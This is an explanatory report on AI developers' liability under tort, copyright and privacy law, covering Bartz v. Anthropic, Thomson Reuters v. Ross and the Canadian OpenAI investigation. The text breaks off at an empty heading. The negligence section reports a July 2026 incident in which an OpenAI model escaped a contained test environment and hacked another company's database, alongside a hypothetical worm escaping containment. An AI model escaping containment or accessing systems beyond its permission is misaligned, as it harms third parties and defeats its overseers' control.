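# The legal duties of AI developers under existing law, and the catastrophic risks that law does not fully cover

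## Legal duties, liability and systemic risk explained

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, work mainly under general law on copyright, privacy, computer security, unlawful content and personal injury. Legislatures and courts made most of that law before these models existed. It also binds deployers, the companies and people that use a model in a product, service or workplace. A few recent statutes add duties that target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and the risk that one contributes to a catastrophe.

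Liability is legal responsibility for a harm or a breach of duty, and it can lead to damages, a fine, a court order or punishment. Whether a developer is liable depends on whom it owed a duty, what fault the other side must show, and who has the power to enforce the duty. A liable developer may not pay the full amount itself if it has insurance, a contract that shifts the cost to a customer, or too little money.

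### Where duties come from and who enforces them

Statutes are the most visible source of duties. The App Association's *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, an industry group's outline, sorts US statutes by the uses of AI they apply to. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in employment, and an employer that uses an algorithm to screen applicants is still responsible for complying. An Illinois statute requires companies to get informed consent before collecting faceprints or voiceprints. Most of the duties in the outline fall on the employer, lender or hospital that uses the system. A developer can be liable for its own conduct, for example if it overstates what a system can do or designs it carelessly.

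Legislatures often leave the detail to regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, reviews AI tools for diagnosis and treatment before they reach the market. Contracts also create duties, but narrower ones. A developer that promises a business customer a certain level of security ordinarily owes that duty only to that customer. The remaining source is tort law, which judges developed case by case and which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury and defamation.

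Remedies depend on the source of the legal duty. A person who wins a tort or contract case usually receives damages, which are money to compensate for the loss. In tort cases, a court may add punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Regulators impose fines or ask courts to do so. A court can also issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it. Prosecutors bring criminal charges for the most serious breaches. Some statutes give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue under the statute. Others can be enforced only by a public authority, so their effect depends on its willingness to act.

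### The 2023 statement by US agencies

Recent American history shows how much that willingness matters. In April 2023 the heads of four federal bodies set out a common position on AI. They led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, says that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". The best-known phrase from that day, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books", comes from Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, in the agency's press release rather than the joint statement.

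The officials said, for example, that a lender that refused credit could not avoid the rules by claiming that its model was too complex, opaque or new, a point the CFPB had made in a 2022 circular. They also pointed out that the FTC had forced companies to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. But the officials noted that their statement created no new rights or obligations. It explained how four agencies interpreted existing laws. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) followed a year later.

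Federal agencies have since removed most of the guidance behind that position. In January 2025, after President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies, the EEOC and the Labor Department took down their advice on AI and workplace discrimination (Cullen, 2025, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*). The CFPB withdrew its circular on complex credit models on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

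Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The doctrine suits AI cases because a model may produce skewed results that no one at the company intended. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the CFPB removed the doctrine from the federal rules on credit discrimination in April 2026; the change took effect on 21 July, and opponents are challenging it in court. On 7 August the FTC announced that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

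Federal agencies still treat older statutes as covering AI, but they have changed their view of what those statutes forbid. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the document behind the August announcement, describes the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act as a flexible provision that adapts to new technologies. A month earlier, the agency had proposed a policy on how Section 5 applies to developers who alter a model's outputs to meet state law, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The National Law Review points out that the deleted federal documents had only explained obligations that remain in force. States have diverged from the federal approach, and the Review notes that California regulations effective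 since October 2025 apply disparate impact to automated employment decisions.

### Negligence

Tort law depends much less on such changes of policy, because injured people bring the cases. It is also unusually broad. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty covers risky conduct of any kind, so it applies to new technologies without a new statute. A court can apply it to the release of a language model as it once did to the sale of a car.

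Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, it is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The injured person, called the plaintiff, must prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

The duty is wide for physical injury and property damage but much narrower for lost money or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer's carelessness caused it to malfunction. The customer lost money but was not physically injured, so she would probably have no claim against the developer under ordinary negligence law.

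Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. Courts look at expert opinion, industry standards and safety statutes, and they often treat a violation of such a statute as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance with regulation usually helps a defendant but is not conclusive. A plaintiff does not have to explain the inner workings of a model, since a court can judge the developer's testing, policies and decision to release. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by arguing that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

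Causation is harder to prove, because the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct led to the injury. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety testing and its chatbot later gives someone physically harmful advice. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, points out that the victim would have to prove that the missing tests would have changed the outcome, perhaps by delaying the release or adding a safeguard. That may be very difficult when the model is opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For example, when a manufacturer failed to print a warning, courts may presume that the user would have heeded it. This reply has force, but relaxing the requirement helps only plaintiffs who know what to complain about. Van der Merwe and colleagues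 observe that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

The last element, damage, is an actual loss of a kind that the law recognises. Without it there is no negligence claim, however reckless the conduct. A developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it therefore owes no damages in negligence if the model causes no such loss.

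Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case that combines these elements. Researchers at a developer ask a new model to write a computer worm as a test of its abilities. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners were foreseeably at risk, the containment was arguably careless, the escape led to the damage, and the damage was to property. None of these elements requires a statute about AI. Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 incident that resembles the first half of this case, in which an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked another company's database.

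### Strict, product and vicarious liability

Three other doctrines can make a company pay in circumstances where negligence would not, or where the company's own carelessness is hard to prove.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. If courts applied it to the training of models capable of attacking power grids, a developer would be liable for a blackout its model caused during training even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution. The law already applies strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, the activity's value to society and how common it is. Frontier development could conceivably qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts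 rarely add to the list. Courts also tend not to hold manufacturers strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left their control, so the developer of a model that anyone can download might escape this form of strict liability.

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. A pedestrian hurt by a car whose AI driving software failed to brake could sue the carmaker over the defect. The field combines strict liability with rules that resemble negligence, in a mix that varies by state, although lawyers sometimes call all of it strict. For a chatbot, the first question is whether software counts as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer was no, unless the software was part of a physical object. In 2026, Ramakrishnan wrote that no state court had clearly settled the question. Even if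 software did count as a product, product liability would not cover harm from models the developer never sold, such as stolen models or those it uses only internally.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, most often an employee. If an engineer carelessly leaves security credentials on a public website and a criminal uses them to steal customers' data, the AI company that employs the engineer may have to pay for the engineer's carelessness. Some scholars would extend this to the "torts" of AI models, holding companies responsible as though the models were employees. Ramakrishnan sees serious difficulties with this extension. Existing law does not treat a model as a legal person, so the model has no liability that could pass to the company. Scholars disagree about which of these rules should govern frontier models.

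### Rules before harm and liability after it

Under all of these tort doctrines, damages come only after an injury, which matters more as the potential harm grows. Lawyers call this *ex post* liability and contrast it with *ex ante* rules, which apply before anything has gone wrong. An ex ante rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to obtain a licence before training it. A regulator can fine a company for breaking such a rule even if nobody has been harmed.

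Tort law and regulation can reinforce each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law adapts to fast-moving technology because courts judge each case on its facts, and that many separate courts are harder for an industry to influence than one agency. A company that breaks a safety rule also gives future plaintiffs strong evidence of negligence. Still, Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to pick one. Cases can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle before they produce a precedent. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no additional financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cause far more damage than that.

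Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage a company from looking for danger. A developer that investigates a risk creates a record that a plaintiff can later use to show that the developer knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. The rules on causation can also make it harder to sue over the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, even though publication may be the riskier choice. When users reach a model through the developer's own service, the logs may contain evidence of who used it for a cyberattack. When the weights are public, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may find the decision to publish careless in itself.

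### Harm, foreseeable risk and society-wide risk

Public debate often confuses three situations that the law treats very differently. In the first, harm has already happened. For example, if a chatbot has encouraged a user to take his own life, his family can sue a specific defendant over a specific injury that happened on a known date.

In the second, a developer has reason to foresee injury to people it could identify, at least as a group. Its own tests might show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers who mention self-harm. The duty of care already applies, and ignoring the tests would later be strong evidence that the developer breached it. Nobody can claim damages yet, but a regulator may have power to step in, and a court can sometimes grant an injunction to people who show that the danger threatens them.

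The third is a society-wide risk with no victim yet. For example, a model might make it easier for a terrorist to produce a biological weapon, which would put almost everyone at risk. No one has an injury to sue over yet, or a stronger claim than anyone else to a court's protection. Tort law is also poorly suited to some society-wide harms even after they occur. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite election interference and damage to the information environment, which may affect millions of people without causing any of them physical injury or loss of property.

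When people called catastrophic risk from AI "unregulated", they usually meant the period before any harm. A careless developer could always expect lawsuits after a disaster, at least from survivors and up to the limit of its assets, but the United States lacked laws requiring precautions in advance. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that the country had little if any regulation of frontier AI development.

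That description is now out of date. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one incident. The thresholds vary by statute. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, though elsewhere people use the phrase loosely for almost any danger to society. The state statutes and the AI Act impose duties that apply before anyone has been hurt. Ramakrishnan cites the California and New York requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, but calls regulation before harm "anemic" because a developer can have a legal duty to describe its precautions while no government body or neutral expert has the power to make sure they are good enough.

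## Copyright: the pirated books and Westlaw headnotes cases

A plaintiff has to prove much less under US copyright law than under negligence law. A copyright owner does not have to prove that a developer was careless, or often even that she lost money. The Copyright Act lets her sue anyone who copies her work without permission, unless an exception applies. AI developers copy books and web pages on an enormous scale, first when they download them and again while they train a model on the cleaned-up text. Their main defence in the American cases has been the fair use exception.

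Authors, news outlets and music labels have filed dozens of copyright suits over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). *Bartz v. Anthropic*, over pirated books, ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, over summaries of court opinions, led to the first ruling by a US appeals court on copying for AI training.

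### The four fair-use factors

Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, and the defendant has to prove that it applies. The law firm Klehr Harrison lists the four factors that courts weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask whether the use is "transformative", which broadly means that it serves a different purpose from the original. A review that quotes a novel is an ordinary example.
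2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets stronger protection than a list of facts.
3. How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the work's value or potential market.

A defendant can win on some factors and still lose the case. The trial judge in *Ross* decided two factors for each side and ruled against the company because he gave more weight to the first and fourth, which went against it. Courts also judge each use of a work separately, so a developer may have a good defence for one copy of a book but not for another.

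### The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2024. Anthropic had built a central library of books. It first downloaded more than seven million files from pirate collections, chiefly Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), and later bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It trained models on selections from the library and kept the rest in case they proved useful.

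In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that training was fair use. He considered it highly transformative because Anthropic had used the books to build a system that writes new text. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup also approved the scanning, because each digital file replaced a print copy Anthropic had bought.

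Alsup reached the opposite result on the pirated library. Each downloaded file took the place of a copy that Anthropic could have bought, and the company kept files even after deciding not to train on them. Anthropic argued that the downloads were a first step towards training, so the defence for training should cover them too. Alsup rejected that argument and sent the claims over the pirated library towards a jury trial. The next month he allowed the three authors to represent a class of everyone with the same kind of claim over the LibGen and PiLiMi files.

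### Statutory damages and the pressure to settle

The decision to certify a class mattered so much because of how US copyright law calculates damages. An owner who registered her work in time can ask for statutory damages instead of proving what she lost. The jury then picks a figure for each work, within a range set by Congress, regardless of how many times the defendant copied that work.

The class could include only books that had a standard book identifier and were registered with the Copyright Office within certain time limits. These requirements reduced seven million files to 482,460 works. The possible totals were as follows:

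| Damages per work | When the figure applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Statutory damages range from $750 to $150,000 a work, and the statute gives a jury little guidance on choosing an amount. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers thought the company had an even chance of losing, and expected an average award of $10,000 a work if it did, a third of the ordinary maximum. The expected cost would be about $2.4 billion. The worst case would have been far more than the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in September 2025, the month the settlement terms became public. If the three authors had sued only for themselves, even the maximum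 award would have been a small expense for the company.

The authors also had reasons to settle. If they won and the jury awarded the ordinary minimum, the class would receive about a quarter of what Anthropic was offering. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) cites earlier warnings that a multi-billion-dollar verdict may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process when a large class seeks statutory damages. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to review the class certification. If it had succeeded, most of the class would have had to sue individually or give up.

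### The settlement and the appeals

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before costs and fees. That is four times the ordinary minimum award, which the court described as the most common one in copyright cases. By April, owners had claimed money for 91.3 percent of the works. Some objectors thought the sum was too low compared with the $150,000 maximum. The judge replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial.

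The settlement released Anthropic from a fairly narrow set of claims. Class members gave up their claims over its past acquisition and copying of the listed books, but kept any claims over what its models produce and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of books missing from the list, including several Italian publishers that had asked to join, gave up no claims. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep its models. One objector had asked for the models to be deleted, which the judge considered outside the scope of the settlement. Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released language model on the LibGen or PiLiMi files.

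The owners of 1,802 works opted out in time. At the statutory maximum, their claims would be worth about $270 million. Twenty-five authors who were leaving the class have filed a new suit against Anthropic, according to news coverage that Currier reposted on a copyright blog.

The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and later for $187.5 million. The judge awarded them about $101.56 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), or roughly $210 a work. By 21 August, law firms had filed two notices of appeal, which challenge only the fees and not the $1.5 billion settlement, as Mealey's reported in *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). The appeals could still affect when authors are paid, because the agreement delays payments until the time for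 appeal has run out or any appeal against approval has ended. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) says that Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in 2027.

Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision on training or on piracy. Other judges do not have to follow it, though they may find his reasoning persuasive.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

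The first appellate ruling came in a suit by Thomson Reuters against a much smaller company. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to look up court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw. A lawyer typed a question in plain language, and the system returned relevant passages from a collection of about ten million judicial opinions. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the memo writers labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often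 the ones that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote. The system learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed its service the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left fair use to a jury. In February 2025, Bibas (2025) acknowledged in *Memorandum Opinion* that he had changed his mind, and he ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. For each one, he concluded that the question in the memo was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the underlying court opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

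On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although ROSS had presented it as one about the future of legal AI. She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright because they had a creative spark, since editors had to choose which point to summarise, which facts to include and how to phrase the result.

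Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), a commentary from a group that favours broad fair use, argues that the court got the doctrine of merger wrong in that part of the ruling. Under merger, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea, since protecting the words would give someone control of the idea. A headnote has to state a rule of law accurately and briefly, which leaves an editor limited room to vary the wording.

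On the first fair-use factor, ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only for training, so its customers never saw them. The court regarded training as an intermediate step and looked at the finished product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and ROSS had used them to build a service with the same purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the judge as calling this use "minimally transformative at best".

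*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) covers the remaining arguments. ROSS relied on older cases in which programmers had to copy software to make programs work together. The court answered that ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions and had used headnotes because it was easier: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." ROSS also pointed out that it had taken well under one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that ROSS had needed none of them. Only the second factor favoured ROSS, and only slightly, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.

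The evidence of market harm, the fourth fair use factor, came largely from ROSS's own conduct. ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms switched. By Brinsa's account, this factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Bibas had gone further in 2025 and also counted the threat to a possible market in licences for AI training data.

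### How far the *Ross* ruling reaches

The opinion states that "ROSS's AI was not a generative AI", meaning that it only returned passages from existing opinions and created no new expression. The two sides had disagreed over how much the case should decide. At the June hearing, ROSS's lawyer told the judges that Bibas's ruling put in question "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). Thomson Reuters asked for a narrow decision. It conceded in its brief that copying for AI training may sometimes be fair use, as quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*.

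Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted two more differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Headnotes are less creative than most of the works in those suits, and ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied from. Even so, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, argues that the reasoning threatens developers of generative models.

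Under the first fair use factor, a developer can no longer assume, at least in the Third Circuit, that training counts as a new purpose in itself. If it trains a model on newspaper articles and sells a news service, a judge could treat it much like ROSS. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because most uses of one don't replace any particular book. The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The California cases fall under the Ninth Circuit, which is free to disagree.

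### *Kadrey v. Meta* and the dispute over market harm

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits on the same court as Alsup, ruled two days after him in June 2025. He also found the training highly transformative and decided for Meta, but he disagreed with Alsup about market harm.

Chhabria was concerned about what he called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could produce so many new ones that human authors sell fewer books, even if the new books copy no passages from theirs. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competitors. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because one person with a model can quickly generate countless competing works. He expected dilution to make unlicensed training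 illegal in many circumstances. But Meta won because the thirteen authors had barely raised the argument and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. He wrote that his decision affected only those authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

Dilution is a much less direct harm than the substitution in *Ross*, where customers switched to a product that did the same job. An author who relies on dilution would need evidence, perhaps from sales figures, that machine-written books are displacing human ones in her part of the market. She would also have to show that training on protected books contributes to that displacement, since a model trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright books might have the same effect.

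Judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm. Bibas counted them, but Alsup and Chhabria did not. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles her to charge for that use. Rights holders can answer that developers sometimes pay for training data, so the market exists whatever the courts decide.

Part of the case against Meta survived. The authors allege that Meta's software, while downloading books by torrent, also uploaded pieces of them to other users (known as seeding). Record of Record, a website with notes on the *Bartz* settlement hearing, listed that claim as still active in 2026. As in *Bartz*, how the developer obtained the books may be harder to defend than training on them.

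### What each side argues

Developers argue that a model transforms the works it learns from into something new. They compare training to reading, which has never required a licence, and say that no company could negotiate with the owner of every page on the web. ROSS also argued that its copying would widen access to the law and that a ruling against it would slow the development of AI.

Rights holders reply that developers copy whole works for profit and then sell systems whose output competes with the original writers. In their view, the number of owners makes licensing expensive but does not excuse a company from paying. *Bartz* gave them an example, because Anthropic had shown that it could buy and scan millions of books.

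The claim that payment is impossible looks weak for published books, which have identifiable sellers, but stronger for the ordinary web, where much of the text has no obvious owner or price. The argument that training is like reading is much more convincing when a model has learned general patterns of language than when it can recite its training text, as in a recent German case.

### Germany, Britain and the EU AI Act

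GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics fixed in a model's weights are legally a copy. It also held that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, and that OpenAI was responsible for them rather than the users who typed the prompts.

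European law has no general fair-use defence, but it has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. OpenAI relied on this exception. The court held that the exception covers copies made for analysis, and that a model which retains whole lyrics goes beyond analysis. OpenAI disputed the judgment, which was open to appeal when the court issued it.

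A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a nearly opposite view of what a model contains. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's pictures. She found only limited trade mark infringement, in images that reproduced Getty's watermarks. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy claim.

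The courts reached different results partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics nearly word for word, while the London judge found that the model before her contained no copies of the photographs. *Getty* also revealed a legal gap, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another whose courts have no power over the training.

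The EU has tried to narrow that gap through the AI Act, which requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Copyright owners can opt their works out of most text and data mining, and the policy must provide for finding and respecting those opt-outs. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act's preamble says that the copyright duty should apply wherever the training took place. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. If a developer ignores an author's opt-out, the Act does not give the author a right to damages, so she would still have to sue under national copyright law.

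### Liability without fault

Direct copyright infringement is a form of strict liability in the United States, so a developer's sincere belief that its copying was legal is no defence. The developer's knowledge or intent does matter when deciding whether it is liable for infringement by its model's users.

Fault does affect damages, and accounts for the gap between $200 and $150,000 a work in the table above. It may also weaken a fair-use defence. ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with a law firm's credentials after learning that this broke the terms of use, and the Third Circuit remarked that this counted against the company, so far as good faith still matters. Using a contractor, LegalEase, did not help ROSS either, and on appeal the company no longer disputed that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying.

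Other countries have different rules on fault. In Germany a court can order an infringer to stop without finding fault, but it can award damages only for intentional or negligent infringement. In Britain, the claim that Getty took to judgment required proof that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that it was dealing in an infringing copy.

American developers can therefore be sure that good intentions will not excuse unlicensed copying, and they know from *Bartz* how much a pirated library can cost. They do not yet know whether the appeals courts will accept generative training as fair use, or whether market dilution will count against it once authors bring evidence. A win can also be of limited value to a copyright owner. Thomson Reuters has established ROSS's liability for 2,243 headnotes, but ROSS stopped trading five years before the appeal was decided.

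## Privacy: the Canadian findings against OpenAI and the annulled Italian fine

The text that developers copy from the web contains a lot of information about people. Data protection law covers information about any identifiable person, and it usually still applies after that information is published online. If someone writes on a public forum about a neighbour's cancer, the writer owns the copyright in the post, but the neighbour has data protection rights.

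Regulators have applied these rules to OpenAI's ChatGPT in two major cases. Four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained its early models, but none fined it. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court later annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Canada's privacy statutes differ in detail but impose much the same duties. An organisation first needs a legal ground for using personal information. The GDPR provides six, including consent and "legitimate interests", which allows an organisation to use information without consent if it has a good reason and the person's interests do not outweigh it. Canadian law relies mainly on consent, with a list of exceptions. Developers that scrape the web cannot easily get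 consent, because they have no contact with most of the people whose details they collect.

The organisation must also collect no more than it needs, but developers have an incentive to collect more because more text generally makes a better model. They must tell people what they collect and why, although someone who has never used a chatbot has little reason to read its developer's privacy policy.

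Accuracy is a separate problem, because a chatbot produces text by predicting likely words and can invent a criminal record for a real person even if every page in its training data was true. People also have rights to see the information an organisation holds about them, to correct it and, in many cases, to have it deleted. Deleting a person's information from a trained model is harder than deleting a customer's row from a database, because training spreads the influence of each page across billions of weights.

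An organisation must keep personal information secure and report serious breaches. Under the GDPR it normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. The duty applies whether the breach was caused by a software bug, a thief or an AI agent that got into someone else's system. Many countries give children's information extra protection, and US states have pursued claims over it under consumer protection law.

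### The Canadian investigation

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023, after someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. The next month the commissioner replaced it with a joint investigation involving the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, provinces that have their own privacy statutes for businesses. *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, published by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia on 6 May 2026, contains the findings of all four regulators.

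The regulators examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. They considered seven issues: whether OpenAI had an appropriate purpose, whether it had valid consent, how open it was, how accurate its models were, whether people could see, correct and delete their information, how long the company kept that information, and whether it took responsibility for complying. They found breaches on all seven, though Quebec's regulator made no finding on openness or accuracy because its statute treats them differently.

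OpenAI refused to let the regulators inspect its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons, so the regulators relied on its written answers, interviews with its staff and their own tests of ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before launching ChatGPT in November 2022, because it had no office or employees in Canada. The regulators replied that OpenAI had already collected Canadians' information to build the product and still held the data.

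### Scraped data

More than 99 percent of the text OpenAI used in the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The rest came from licensed sources such as news publishers. OpenAI removed pirated and pornographic sites and, for GPT-4, websites that compile people's contact details. It did not remove social media or websites aimed at children. The regulators concluded that the trillions of words in the training text must have included medical details, political opinions and information about children, some of it posted by people other than those it described.

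All four regulators accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate purpose, but they objected to how much personal information OpenAI had collected to do it. OpenAI called the information "incidental" and said that no less intrusive method would have produced a capable model, because a model has to learn how people write informally. The regulators rejected this partly because OpenAI told them during the investigation that it had built a filter to find and mask private people's names, phone numbers and similar details before training. In their view, the filter showed that a less intrusive method had been possible all along.

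That inference is open to doubt, because the filter OpenAI built later does not prove that it could have built one in 2022 at a similar cost. The finding is better supported by OpenAI's choice not to exclude certain sources, such as websites aimed at children, which it could have left out without new technology.

### Consent

OpenAI argued that people who put information on the open web had given implied consent to its use in training. Under Canadian guidelines, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that the first two conditions applied to the scraped data, so implied consent was not enough. For example, someone who reviewed a restaurant in 2012 could not have expected the review to be used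 to train a kind of product that did not yet exist. People whom others had written about online had not given even implied consent, because they had not posted the information themselves.

OpenAI cited an Alberta court decision that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators answered that search engines were familiar and led users to existing pages, whereas ChatGPT was new and generated its own text, some of it false. The three statutes have an exception for "publicly available" information, but it covers only certain sources, such as directories and registries, not everything publicly accessible online.

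OpenAI also trained its models on some of its users' conversations. The regulators considered this proportionate, because OpenAI had separated the chats from users' accounts and removed some identifying details. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI should have asked for express consent instead of showing users a notice once, when they opened an account. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history, which the regulators called a "deceptive design pattern".

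### Accuracy and deletion

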